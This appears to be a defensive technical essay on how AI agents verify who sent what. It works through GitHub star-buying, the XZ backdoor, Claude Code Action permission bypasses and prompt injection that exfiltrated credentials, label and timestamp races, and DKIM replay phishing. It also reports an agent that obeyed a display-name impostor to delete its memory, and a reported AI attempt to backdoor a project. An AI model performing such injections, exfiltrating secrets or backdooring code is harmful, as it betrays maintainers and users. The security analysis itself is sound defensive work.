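Suppose an agent may install software only if the repository has at least 500 stars and the owner's account is at least two years old. index.vn reports prices of $0.03 to $0.10 for a basic star and $0.80 to $0.90 for one from an older account with real activity, which GitHub is less likely to remove. Accounts with five years of commits sell for around $5,000. An attacker can combine these in several ways:

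| How the attacker meets the rule | Stars | Account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic stars, own account registered two years ago | $15–50 | $0 | $15–50 |
| Stars from older accounts, own account registered two years ago | $400–450 | $0 | $400–450 |
| Basic stars, bought account | $15–50 | about $5,000 | about $5,015–5,050 |
| Stars from older accounts, bought account | $400–450 | about $5,000 | about $5,400–5,450 |

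The last two rows overstate the cost of satisfying this rule, because it doesn't require a five-year-old account. The attacker can also use one account for several repositories. For ten repositories with basic stars, the total is between $5,150 and $5,500, or $515 to $550 per repository.

Raising the star threshold to 5,000 would make the stars ten times as expensive, but it would also exclude most honest software. Raising the age requirement would do even less to deter someone who planned ahead, because a seller can age a thousand accounts in the same two years it takes to age one.

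### Why counting accounts fails

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analysed this weakness in networks where computers interact with unknown parties. In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many.

A network can try to tell identities apart by making each one prove it has some resource. If every identity has to solve a puzzle within the same ten seconds, an attacker whose computer is a hundred times as powerful as the weakest permitted one can pass as a hundred participants. If the puzzles come at different times, the attacker can reuse the computer for any number of identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help once enough of the accepted ones are fake. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

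GitHub is a central authority, but it certifies accounts rather than people. Its terms limit each person to one free account, but it doesn't require proof of identity to open one.

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied which ways of computing reputation could withstand fake identities. They modeled trust as a network in which each point is an identity and each link has a number for how much one identity trusts another. A reputation mechanism uses this network to give every identity a score, and it is sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by splitting into several identities.

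A reputation mechanism is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and treats no identity as special. Such a mechanism provably cannot be both useful and sybilproof, because an attacker can register enough accounts to copy the entire honest network, including its links. One fake account then occupies the same position in the copy as the most respected person does in the original, so the mechanism has to give both the same score. Star counts are symmetric because a star from a stranger's new account adds as much as one from an expert.

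The copy is useless if the mechanism measures trust outwards from one identity that the user has chosen. Imagine trust as water flowing through pipes, where the number on each link is the pipe's capacity. An identity's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the chosen starting point:

```
Project --5--> Ana --1--> Kit --100--> 1,000 fake accounts
```

Ana's score is 5 and Kit's is 1, because all the water that reaches Kit has to go through the narrow pipe from Ana. Kit can add 1,000 accounts and connect them with pipes of any size without raising that score, but the same accounts would add 1,000 to a star count.

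Cheng and Friedman showed that this protects the score but not always the ranking. Someone whose links carry flow to a rival can rearrange them to lower the rival's score and so move up the ranking. Scoring each identity by its single best path, instead of adding up the flow over several paths, prevents this too.

This protection can still fail if the program scores each account separately. Each of Kit's fake accounts would score 1, so Kit could satisfy a rule that requires approval from three accounts with a score of at least 1. The program has to measure how much trust can flow to the three approvers together, which is still only 1. The whole method also depends on Ana, because Kit's score rises to 5 if she trusts Kit with 5 instead of 1.

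### XZ Utils: a history that was real

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan opened a GitHub account and began sending Collin useful patches. The following year, accounts with almost no other presence online complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Many investigators think whoever ran the Jia Tan account also ran these, though nobody has proved it. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan the right to change the code, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

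Version 5.6.0 of XZ, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor that could let anyone with a particular key run commands on affected servers through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed in March that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to XZ. By then the release had reached several test versions of Linux but few of the stable ones that most servers run.

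No threshold on account age or past contributions would have stopped this release. The account was three years old, and its owner had done real work on the project. Measuring trust from a chosen starting point wouldn't have helped either, because Collin, the obvious person to start from, trusted Jia Tan. The warning sign was in the release archive, which included a malicious build script that was not in the public repository. Comparing the two would have revealed the script, but someone would have had to look closely, because such archives often contain extra files for innocent reasons.

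### Costly signals still stop cheap attacks

Defenders of reputation checks can reply that few attackers are as patient as Jia Tan. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine accounts that posted fake installers for popular AI tools within two hours in November 2026. The repositories' stars were bought, but the accounts were brand new, so a rule requiring accounts to be at least a month old would have rejected them all. A 500-star minimum would also have hindered the Roblox campaign. At one repository every 30 seconds, the campaign would make 2,880 a day, and buying 500 basic stars for each would cost at least $43,200 a day.

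The reply holds for attacks that depend on volume, but an attacker can concentrate the stars on fewer repositories. At 200,000 stars, the least that "hundreds of thousands" can mean, 400 repositories would pass the threshold. For a target as widely installed as Cline, $5,000 is little to pay. The rule also rejects honest newcomers, who have no reason to buy stars and can't make their accounts older.

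A long history of real work may also become easier to build. The Hacker News reported that Claude Mythos 5's attempt to backdoor an open-source project lasted 34 hours. Jia Tan's attempt took about three years, most of it spent on useful work. An AI agent could do useful work under many names at once, though nobody has yet shown how much effort this would save.

Reputation is therefore a reasonable way to decide what an agent looks at first, or which strangers' issues it leaves for a person to read, because a mistake there does little harm. Installing a package is riskier because it runs a stranger's code. Since an attacker can buy stars, a project can instead keep its own list of packages and exact versions that somebody has reviewed, including their dependencies.

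## A bot's name taken for permission: the Claude Code GitHub Action

Write access is a better basis for a check than reputation. A project's owners can't control who stars it, but they decide who may change its code, so an attacker can't buy that permission from a stranger. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs its coding agent inside GitHub workflows, relies on write access. According to Anthropic's *Security* page, only users with write access can trigger the Action by default. In January 2026 a researcher found that the Action's code also accepted programs that anyone could register.

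### What the Action can change

Projects use the Action to review code, sort issues and write code changes. In tag mode, Claude responds to requests that mention @claude in an issue, comment or review. In agent mode, Claude carries out instructions in the workflow, such as looking for duplicates of a new issue, whenever the workflow runs.

Claude normally acts on GitHub through a GitHub App, which is a program registered with GitHub that has its own name and permissions. An administrator installs Anthropic's app on the repository. Anthropic says the Action relies on three permissions, which let it read and write the repository's files, issues and pull requests. The app also requests permissions, including write access to workflows, for features that Anthropic hasn't built yet, and anyone who steals the app's token gets those permissions too.

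The Action obtains a new token for each run. It sends Anthropic's server a short-lived GitHub identity token, and the server returns an app token for that one repository. The project therefore doesn't need to store a powerful token. However, the identity token doesn't show whose text Claude is reading, so the protection depends on who can start a run.

### The "[bot]" rule

GitHub calls the account that caused an event the actor, so whoever opens an issue is the actor of the workflow run that follows. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, a report for the security company GMO Flatt Security, quotes the function that examined the actor. In simplified form, it worked like this:

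```
if the actor's name ends in "[bot]":               allow
if the actor has write or admin permission here:   allow
otherwise:                                         refuse
```

GitHub itself adds "[bot]" to an app's name, and an ordinary username can't contain square brackets. The name was therefore authentic, unlike the author name in a Git commit, and correctly showed that the actor was an app.

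The function wrongly treated every app as trusted. RyotaK explains that this seems reasonable because administrators choose which apps to install, but they choose only for their own repositories. Anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository and use its token to open an issue on any public repository, even if the target project hasn't installed the app or granted it anything. Because the function checked the name first, it allowed such an app without looking up its permission.

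Tag mode had another check that would have caught this. It looked up the actor's account type on GitHub and refused any type except "User". Agent mode didn't call it. A comment in Anthropic's fix describes the check as a way to prevent loops in which bots trigger one another, which suggests how the omission could happen. Developers who thought of the check that way had less reason to notice that it also kept strangers' apps out.

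Anthropic's documentation page *Security* (2025), in an edition from two months before the discovery, said that apps and bots couldn't trigger the Action by default. That was true in tag mode but not in agent mode, so a careful maintainer who read the page had no reason to add a check.

### From an issue to the Action's own code

Getting past the check only let an attacker put text in front of Claude. RyotaK then used an issue description that looked like an error message with recovery instructions. Claude followed the instructions, read the running job's credentials and wrote them into the issue, where the attacker could collect them. The attacker could then use those credentials to repeat the exchange with Anthropic's server and get an app token that could change the repository.

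The Action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the Action and reached the projects that use it. Anthropic's example workflow refers to the Action by the tag "v1", which someone with write access can point at new code. A project that had pinned the Action to a full commit hash would have kept running the old version, so RyotaK slightly overstates the risk in writing that every project using the Action would have been compromised.

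RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by running the account-type check in agent mode as well. Several more rounds of bypasses and fixes followed between February and April. Anthropic stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, because Claude could be led to put secrets in it. It also removed secrets from the environment of programs Claude starts and restricted the command Claude uses to view issues. Version 1.0.94 of the Action contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, a standard severity scale, and paid a $3,800 bounty, plus $1,000 for the bypasses.

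The later work matters because the permission check is only one barrier. In late April, Microsoft reported that Claude's file-reading tool could still reach secrets that Anthropic had removed from shell commands, and Anthropic blocked this on 5 May. Claude sometimes refuses injected instructions, but a project can't rely on it to do so every time. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes an autonomous bot that tried in February to steer a Claude-based reviewer through a poisoned configuration file, and Claude recognised the attempt.

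### A trusted author, somebody else's text

On 17 January RyotaK reported another route, which began with a setting in Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues. The setting let any account trigger the Action, as it did at Cline, so that the bot could respond to new reporters. Anthropic labels the setting risky and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that only label issues. RyotaK advises against using it at all. The permission needed to label an issue also allows editing and deleting other people's issues, and the job has access to the key used to pay for Claude.

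A stranger could use the example workflow to obtain a token that could edit issues. The token could not change code, but it could help the attacker reach a more powerful workflow:

1. A maintainer opens an issue that mentions @claude, and GitHub starts a tag-mode run with the maintainer as its actor.
2. The attacker uses the stolen token to rewrite the issue.
3. The Action looks up the maintainer's permission and continues.
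4. Claude fetches the issue and reads the attacker's text.

The maintainer had opened the issue and did have write access, but the record of that event did not establish that the text Claude fetched afterwards could be trusted. The same attack works when the maintainer's request is a comment, because Claude also reads the surrounding issue. The attacker needs good timing, since the stolen token expires when the job it came from ends.

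Anthropic's mitigation is to ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. This is simpler than storing a hash of the approved text, but it needs the right cutoff time. In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Sood found that version 1.0.185 tied the permission check and the cutoff to different events, which let an attacker move the cutoff by relabelling an issue.

The Action can also use the text that GitHub sends with the event instead of fetching it again, so later edits can't affect that text. Anthropic's *Releases* lists this change for issue titles in version 1.0.29. But an event doesn't include every earlier comment in a long discussion, so the Action still has to fetch those comments and decide which to show Claude.

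Neither method deals with hostile text that was there before the trigger. A maintainer who mentions @claude under a stranger's bug report authorises a run, perhaps without having read the whole report. Microsoft observed injections inside HTML comments, which a browser hides but a model receives. Anthropic strips these comments and other kinds of hidden text, though it warns that attackers may find new ways to hide instructions. It also lets a project list the accounts whose comments Claude may see, so that the action checks each comment's author as well as the person who started the run.

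### Name, account type or permission

The Action's developers had three facts available about an actor. Used alone, each would have given different results:

| Rule for allowing a run | What a pass proves | Maintainer's personal account | Stranger's personal account | Stranger's app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name ends in "[bot]" | The actor is an app | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Account type is "User" | The actor is an ordinary account, not an app | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
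| Actor has write permission on this repository | The project lets this actor change its code | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Only the last rule matches what Anthropic promises in its documentation. Checking the account type can't replace that rule, because anyone can open an ordinary account. The function that checks account type has "human" in its name, but a script can use an ordinary account too, so the check doesn't prove that a person is present.

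The fix combines the rules, so a stranger's app passes the name test but fails the account-type check, and a stranger's personal account fails the permission lookup. This is safe only if both functions run, and the original vulnerability appeared because one of them didn't. A single permission test for every actor, including apps, would be harder to get wrong.

Projects do want some bots to start runs, such as Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies. The Action's setting for this accepts either a list of names or an asterisk for all bots. On a public repository, the asterisk brings back the original vulnerability. Anthropic has since added a warning that an allowed bot needs neither write access nor an installation on the repository. OpenAI's *Security*, the equivalent page for the Action that runs its coding agent Codex, describes a safer setting that requires projects to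 list each custom bot by name and doesn't accept an asterisk. Listing exact names is safer because each one identifies a single app, while anyone can create an account whose name ends in "[bot]".

Even a correctly named bot may pass on a stranger's words. For example, if a bot copies customers' bug reports into GitHub, its name shows which program posted a report but not who wrote it.

### GitHub's actor rules

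Each project that uses such an Action depends on the Action's own code to check the actor. On 18 June 2026, GitHub released a public preview of workflow execution protections, which check the actor and event before a run starts. An administrator lists the permitted actors and events, and GitHub compares each run with the list. Actor rules can name individual users, repository roles, GitHub Apps, Dependabot and GitHub's coding agent Copilot. Event rules cover the events that trigger runs, such as a push or a pull request.

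The rules are in the repository's or organisation's settings, outside the workflow files. Previously, GitHub followed the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run, so an attacker with access to the repository could rewrite the file. Actor rules also let a project give someone write access without letting them run workflows. This makes them stricter than the Action's own rule, which requires only write access.

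GitHub made the protections generally available on 17 September, according to *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026). Rules had previously covered the whole repository, but the release added rules for individual workflow files. A project with AI agents can now let strangers run a harmless issue-sorting workflow while allowing only maintainers to run the one that can change code.

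A rule admitting only actors with write access should have stopped RyotaK's app before the Action ran. It wouldn't have stopped the edited issue, because the maintainer really was the actor. It also can't protect a workflow that has to accept strangers. The remedy there is still to limit what the agent can do.

GitHub has added two other protections since June. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that on 28 July GitHub began holding runs it considers potentially malicious in public repositories until someone with write access approves them. GitHub hasn't disclosed which signals it uses or how often it expects false alarms, so a project can't tell which attacks this would catch.

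The other change concerns `pull_request_target`, an event that starts a workflow with access to the project's secrets when somebody proposes a change, even from a fork. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block this event from 2 December unless an administrator had allowed it. GitHub had first planned to start the block on 2 November. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the event is safe while the workflow runs only the project's own code, but that developers often make the workflow run code from the fork.

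The block doesn't cover either of RyotaK's attacks, which used workflows that start when somebody opens an issue or posts a comment. GitHub warns that a workflow started by a comment is just as vulnerable if it fetches and runs a fork's code.

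## Labels and timestamps tied to the wrong event

A maintainer who starts an agent approves both the run and the text the agent will read. In August 2026, CodeAnt AI reported that when a label started a run of the Claude Code Action, a person without write access could move the cutoff after which the Action ignores comments. GitHub itself had recorded every label, account and time the Action used, so the attacker did not need to forge anything.

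### A label as approval

Most labels, such as "bug" or "documentation", sort issues, but a project can also use a label to start a GitHub workflow. For example, a maintainer might read an issue and apply the label "claude" to have Claude handle it. The job may wait in a queue before it fetches the comments, and on a public repository strangers can usually add more in the meantime. The Action therefore uses the time when the label was applied as a cutoff, so that Claude sees the discussion as it stood when the maintainer approved it.

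According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, people with the triage role can apply and remove existing labels, close issues and hide comments, but they can't create labels, edit other people's comments or push code. GitHub's *Expanding REST API support for triage and maintain roles* (2020) reports that they can also change labels from a script, which helps in an attack that depends on timing.

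The triage role doesn't include permission to run workflows, but if a label triggers a workflow, a triage collaborator can start it by applying that label. The label alone is poor proof that a maintainer approved anything, so the Action is right to look up the permission of whoever applied it.

### The newest label with the right name

The permission check in version 1.0.185 of the Action read the actor from the event that had started the run. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, explains that the Action got the time from somewhere else. It asked GitHub for the issue's event history and searched it, in simplified form, like this:

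```
matches = all events that added the label "claude" to this issue
cutoff  = time of the newest match
```

If the label has been on the issue only once, the newest event is the right one. In Jha's example there are two:

- **10:01** A maintainer applies the label "claude". GitHub starts a run, and the maintainer passes the permission check.
- **10:02** A collaborator with the triage role posts a comment.
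- **10:03** The collaborator removes the label and applies it again.

The maintainer's run then takes its cutoff from the 10:03 event, so it lets in the comment from 10:02. The relabelling also triggers the workflow a second time, and the Action rejects that run because the collaborator has no write permission. The collaborator doesn't need that second run, because the maintainer's run has already passed the permission check.

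The Action failed the question about binding, one of the five to ask about any field. The label "claude" can be added to the same issue many times, and each addition is a separate event. According to GitHub's *issue event types*, each event has its own identifier and a record of the account that caused it. The lookup used neither, though either would have distinguished the two events in Jha's example.

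If the collaborator had posted the same comment at 10:00, it would have reached Claude even without the flaw, but the maintainer could have read it before applying the label. The cutoff only helps projects whose maintainers read the whole issue first, and with the flaw, even doing so didn't protect them.

### How CodeAnt tested the flaw

CodeAnt tested the flaw in two stages. In the first, it fed simulated GitHub responses to the release's own code for checking permission, finding the cutoff and building the prompt. The comment appeared in the final prompt only when the cutoff moved, and three repeats gave identical prompts.

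The second stage used the copy of Claude Code that comes with the Action, with its normal tools for editing, committing and pushing. It ran on a local repository with fake credentials. The maintainer's task was to copy the latest "RELEASE_APPROVAL" value from the discussion into a file and push the file, and the collaborator's comment supplied such a value. Jha compares five cases:

| Case | Permission check | Cutoff | Comment in the prompt | Result |
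|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage collaborator tries to start the run | Refused | Not reached | No | Nothing written |
| Only the maintainer applies the label | Allowed | 10:01 | No | No file |
| Someone later applies a different label | Allowed | 10:01 | No | No file |
| Triage collaborator reapplies the same label | Allowed | 10:03 | Yes | File committed and pushed |
| Same relabelling, but the lookup requires the maintainer's account | Allowed | 10:01 | No | No file |

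These are good controls, because they show that the attack depends on reusing the same label name and that matching the account stops it.

The comment contained only a value and no instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions in comments wouldn't have helped. Claude did what the maintainer had asked, using data it should never have received.

The tests don't show how often the attack would work on a live project. There, the collaborator has to relabel the issue after the maintainer's run starts but before the Action looks up the cutoff. The tests used simulated responses, which removed that timing constraint. CodeAnt also used a local stand-in for the model service, so the second stage shows that the Action would push the file if the model carried out the task, but not how reliably Claude would carry it out.

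### Who could use it, and whether a fix exists

The attack requires a project that starts the Action when a label is added and gives it a token that can write to the repository. The attacker also needs the triage role on that project, the right timing, and a task whose result depends on the comment they insert. Depending on the task, the comment could affect source code, configuration or a file that approves a release.

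Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, close to the 7.8 for the vulnerabilities RyotaK reported. RyotaK's bypass was probably more dangerous in practice because any stranger could use it, while this flaw requires the triage role, which a project has to grant. But projects may give that role to volunteers they don't know well because it doesn't let them change code, and an attacker could also take over a volunteer's account.

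CodeAnt discovered the flaw it reported, and it sells code review and security testing. Sood's post about the flaw recommends CodeAnt's product for catching such bugs, so the company has a reason to make the flaw sound important. Still, the technical claim is easy to check, because Jha names the exact release and reproduces the logic of the faulty lookup.

According to Jha, CodeAnt reported the flaw on 5 August and Anthropic validated it on 13 August. No fixed version had been confirmed by 24 August, and no advisory announcing one seems to have appeared by early December. Anthropic may have fixed the lookup without announcing it, so a project that starts the Action by label should check which version it runs.

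Jha recommends that, until a project has confirmed a fix, it restrict who can apply the trigger label and have someone review Claude's commits before any deployment job uses them. The first measure is awkward on GitHub because, in its standard roles, a single permission covers applying all labels. A project would have to take the triage role away from people or start the Action another way.

### Finding the right event

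The most direct remedy is to track the event by its unique identifier from the permission check onwards. Reapplying a label creates a new event with a new identifier, so the Action couldn't confuse the two. However, Jha recommends this only where GitHub supplies the identifier with the event that starts the run. If the Action has to search for the identifier afterwards, it must again choose between similar events.

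Requiring the same account is simpler, but it fails if the maintainer reapplies the label. Suppose the maintainer thinks the run is stuck and does this at 10:05. If the first run hasn't yet looked up its cutoff, it will use 10:05 and include everything posted since 10:01, whether or not the maintainer has read it.

The Action could also ignore any label event that occurred after GitHub delivered the notice that started the run. If the notice arrived at 10:01, the Action would reject the relabelling at 10:03. This leaves a gap of perhaps a few seconds between the maintainer's click and the delivery, and the gap grows if the Action instead uses the time the job leaves the queue as the cutoff.

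The Action could also refuse to run whenever several events fit. That protects the code, but a triage collaborator could then block a run by reapplying the label, and the Action would reject issues that somebody had innocently labelled twice. This check works better as the last step, after the program has discarded events by other accounts and events that came too late, because few legitimate runs would then have more than one candidate left.

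Locking the discussion avoids some of this bookkeeping. GitHub's *Triggers* describes a setting that locks an issue while an agent works on it in Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running AI agents in workflows. The workflow applies the lock after it starts, so a comment can still arrive between the trigger and the lock. GitHub also skips the lock on pull requests without a warning, and the documentation doesn't say whether a triage collaborator can still change the labels on a locked issue.

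### "Safe to test"

Maintainers used labels to approve code before they used them to approve text for agents. Testing a pull request means running its code, which is dangerous in a workflow with access to the project's secrets. GitHub Security Lab warned about this in 2021, according to the security company Socket (2026). One of the lab's suggestions was to run such a workflow only on pull requests with a label like "safe to test", which would show that someone with write access had reviewed the code.

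The team called this a temporary solution because the pull request's author can push new code after the maintainer applies the label but before the workflow starts. The label is also weaker evidence than the advice implied, since someone with only the triage role can apply it.

The example workflow that came with the advice has another weakness. It starts when someone applies any label, then checks whether the pull request has the label "safe to test". If a maintainer approves the code with that label on Monday and adds the label "documentation" on Friday, the workflow runs again because "safe to test" is still there. That second run may use code that the author pushed after the maintainer's approval.

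Comments used as approval have the same problem. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes a bot at NVIDIA that copied a stranger's code into the project's own repository for testing once a maintainer commented "/ok to test". In a lab copy, BoostSecurity ran a script that waited for this comment and immediately pushed a malicious commit, which the bot copied. The script could then restore the harmless version, often before the maintainer's page refreshed. Khan's *Who's SHA is it Anyway* reports that the same race condition in Google Cloud Build earned a $30,000 reward.

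GitHub's design makes this mistake easy. Its notice of a comment on a pull request includes the pull request's number but not the hash of the latest commit. A program has to look up the hash afterwards, and the author may have pushed another commit by then. Red Hat notes that GitLab and Bitbucket include the hash in the notice.

### Approving a hash instead

NVIDIA fixed its bot by requiring the maintainer to write the commit's hash after "/ok to test". Any later push has a different hash, so the approval doesn't cover it. Red Hat's *Mitigate the Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use (TOCTOU) race condition vulnerability* describes a similar option for OpenShift Pipelines, its build system. The maintainer must copy the hash from the version they reviewed, because the newest commit may have been pushed after the review. The hash doesn't cover anything the code downloads while it runs.

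BoostSecurity prefers GitHub's review feature because a single review event contains both the reviewer's comment and the hash of the commit they were viewing, so the maintainer doesn't have to copy the hash. But people with only read access can also submit reviews, so the check still has to look up the reviewer's permission.

Some projects compare times instead, which is easier to get wrong. GitHub's Branch Deploy Action, which deploys code when a maintainer comments ".deploy", checked that the latest commit was older than the comment. GitHub Security Lab pointed out that the check used the commit's author date, which the attacker controls. An attacker could prepare a commit in advance and push it after the approval.

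A script used by the Jupyter Notebook project, which makes a popular programming tool, was meant to check a better field, the time of the last push. BoostSecurity found that the script looked for this time in the wrong part of GitHub's response, got an empty value and silently skipped the check. The project disabled the workflow in November 2025. A safer script would have stopped the run when the value was missing.

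Even a time recorded by GitHub can be wrong. One tool that verifies how projects protect their code relied on GitHub's record of when a branch's protection rules last changed. BoostSecurity showed that a maintainer could switch the protection off, push a commit and switch it on again without changing the recorded time. GitHub fixed the bug in July 2025.

The original form of the race is now harder to create by accident. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of `actions/checkout` that blocks workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` from fetching a fork's code. That event has also been blocked by default since December, so a public project that still uses "safe to test" in the old way has to override two protections. However, the checkout protection doesn't cover workflows that start on a comment, and GitHub warns that it also doesn't block code fetched directly with Git.

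Agents that read issues are exposed to the same race, and an issue has no ready-made hash for a maintainer to approve. After a maintainer assigned GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to an issue, the issue's author had about three seconds to replace the text before Copilot read it, according to BoostSecurity, which reported the flaw in June 2025. GitHub has since fixed it. A program could compute its own hash of an issue and its comments, but it would have to hash the version that the maintainer saw.

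## Email, chat and agent messages: what a sender field proves

A program can look up on GitHub which account posted a comment. But no single company runs email, so a server that receives a message must infer its origin from what the sending server supplies. Chat platforms record who posted what, but an agent may look at the wrong part of the record. Agents that take tasks from other agents often have only a line of text to identify the sender.

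### The four senders of one email

An email can name its sender in four places. The *display name* is the name a mail program shows, such as "Ana Ruiz". The *From address* is the email address beside it, such as ana@example.org. The *envelope sender* is an address that the sending server gives the receiving server before the message itself, and most readers never see it. The *signing domain* is part of a digital signature that the sending side may attach. All four can differ for legitimate reasons, such as when a company pays a mailing service to send its invoices.

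SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the envelope sender. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the headers, and the receiving server verifies the signature with the signing domain's published public key.

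Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the From address, which is the one people read. Herr and Levine (2026), who edited the current DMARC standard, point out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* that a bad actor can pass by publishing an SPF list for their own domain or signing messages with that domain. DMARC therefore passes a message only if the From address's domain is "aligned" with a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment, which nearly all domain owners use, also accepts news.example.org for example.org.

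Suppose Ana's company sends an invoice through a mailing service at example.net:

```
Envelope sender:  bounces@example.net
From:             Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
DKIM signature:   d=example.org
```

The receiving server first looks up example.net's list and finds the service's server there, so SPF passes for example.net. It then fetches example.org's public key and verifies the signature, so DKIM passes for example.org. Finally it compares both domains with the From address. The SPF domain doesn't match but the DKIM domain does, and one match is enough for DMARC. An attacker who owns example.com gets different results:

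| | Ana's invoice | Attacker forges the address | Attacker forges only the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| From | Ana Ruiz, ana@example.org | Ana Ruiz, ana@example.org | Ana Ruiz, billing@example.com |
| SPF | Pass for example.net | Pass for example.com | Pass for example.com |
| DKIM | Pass for example.org | Pass for example.com | Pass for example.com |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In the last column, which matters most for an assistant, the attacker owns example.com, so every check passes and only the display name is false. The standard explicitly excludes display names and lookalike domains from its scope.

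DMARC also doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, so whether a colleague of Ana's can send mail as Ana depends on their company's servers. Under relaxed alignment, somebody who controls a neglected subdomain such as old.example.org can send mail from example.org addresses and pass DMARC. The standard doesn't cover messages with two From lines, and Herr and Levine warn that an attacker can use such a message to get a forged address displayed. The two author lines that defeated GitHub's commit signing worked in much the same way.

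A failed check doesn't prove that a message is forged, because some legitimate mail fails. The domain's owner can ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but the servers don't have to comply.

### A phishing email that Google had signed

In April 2025 Nick Johnson, the lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, received a security alert from Google about a subpoena for his account's contents. According to Daily Security Review's *Attackers Abuse Google OAuth in Sophisticated DKIM Replay Phishing Scheme*, the message appeared in the same thread as genuine alerts from Google. Johnson noticed that its link led to a copy of Google's support portal on sites.google.com, where users can publish their own pages.

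Slavin's *Phishers abuse Google sites and DKIM replay to send fake emails* describes how an attacker got Google to sign a phishing message. The attacker opened a Google account and registered an OAuth app, a program that can ask users for access to their Google accounts. Developers choose their app's name, and the attacker put the whole phishing message in this one. When the attacker gave the app access to their own account, Google automatically sent them a signed security alert that included the app's name. The attacker then forwarded the alert to the victims through other mail servers without changing the signed parts.

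Engineers call this a DKIM replay attack. Word to the Wise's *DKIM replay attacks* (2014) explains that a signature covers the body, the subject and any other headers the sender chooses, but can't cover the envelope recipient. The signature on a message to one person therefore stays valid when somebody resends the message to a thousand others. The post argues that DKIM limits the damage by preventing any change to the content, and suggests that a phisher would gain little from resending somebody else's words. In the Google case, however, the attacker had supplied the words before Google signed them.

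The forwarded alert came from a server unrelated to Google. But DMARC needs only one aligned pass, from either SPF or DKIM, and Abnormal AI notes that the intact DKIM signature provided it.

The weakness was well known, and the DKIM standard itself describes it, as Chuang (2022) pointed out in *DKIM Replay Problem Statement and Scenarios*. An internet standards group took up the problem in 2023, but its draft has since expired. Apostol (2025) reports in *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit* that Google first declined to act on Johnson's report, then agreed to fix the OAuth bug. That fix concerns app names, so replay remains possible for any signed message that an outsider can insert text into.

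Google's alert system had the same problem as Hardy's compiler. It had the authority to sign for Google, and it signed a stranger's text. The signature was genuine, but it didn't show that anyone at Google had written or read the text. Under the DMARC standard, a pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, but implies nothing about the value of the message.

### An assistant that trusts a known sender

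*The Content Is the Attack Surface* proposed that an email assistant check the sender and the thread. The message to Johnson would have passed both checks. If a user had told an assistant to follow security instructions from Google, code that required a DMARC pass and Google's exact address would have let the attacker's text through.

A stricter check could require both SPF and DKIM to pass with aligned domains. That would have rejected the replayed alert, because the attacker's server wasn't on Google's list. But it would also reject legitimate mail that a university or former employer forwards, since forwarding changes the sending server. And it wouldn't help when a service sends a stranger's words directly to the victim. For example, GitHub's notification emails come from GitHub, but they contain whatever somebody wrote in a comment.

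For mail from a person, a DMARC pass and an exact address are good enough for deciding which messages to summarise first or for filing an invoice under the right supplier, but they are a poor basis for paying the invoice. An attacker who has taken over the sender's mailbox passes every check, and the real sender may forward a customer's message without reading all of it. Before the assistant pays anyone or changes bank details, it should get the user's approval by some route other than the email. It should also take the DMARC result from the user's own mail server, because the body of an email can contain a forged sender line.

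### The owner's name in a new chat

Users of the chat platform Discord can change their display names, but each account has a fixed user ID. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, tested what an agent does when the display name and user ID point to different people. The researchers ran agents built on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the altered Cline release installed, and spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

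One of the agents, Ash, belonged to someone called Chris. A researcher asked Ash for private information about other users, but Ash refused and referred the request to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID hadn't changed and refused again.

The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash under the name "Chris". In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had noted. It accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It then complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassign administrative access. Another researcher later used the same trick to make Ash email all its contacts a defamatory warning about an invented person.

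Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so the study gives no success rate. The impersonation failed in the old channel because Ash could compare the new "Chris" with an account it had already seen, and it succeeded in the new channel because Ash had no earlier account to compare it with.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions. They add that this works on only one platform, and that other services the agent uses may not all provide a stable ID. Their solution also requires the model to compare the IDs itself. Discord gives the agent's software the sender's ID with each message, so ordinary code could compare it with the owner's before the model reads the message, and make the shutdown and file tools available only if the two match.

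### A metadata envelope written by software

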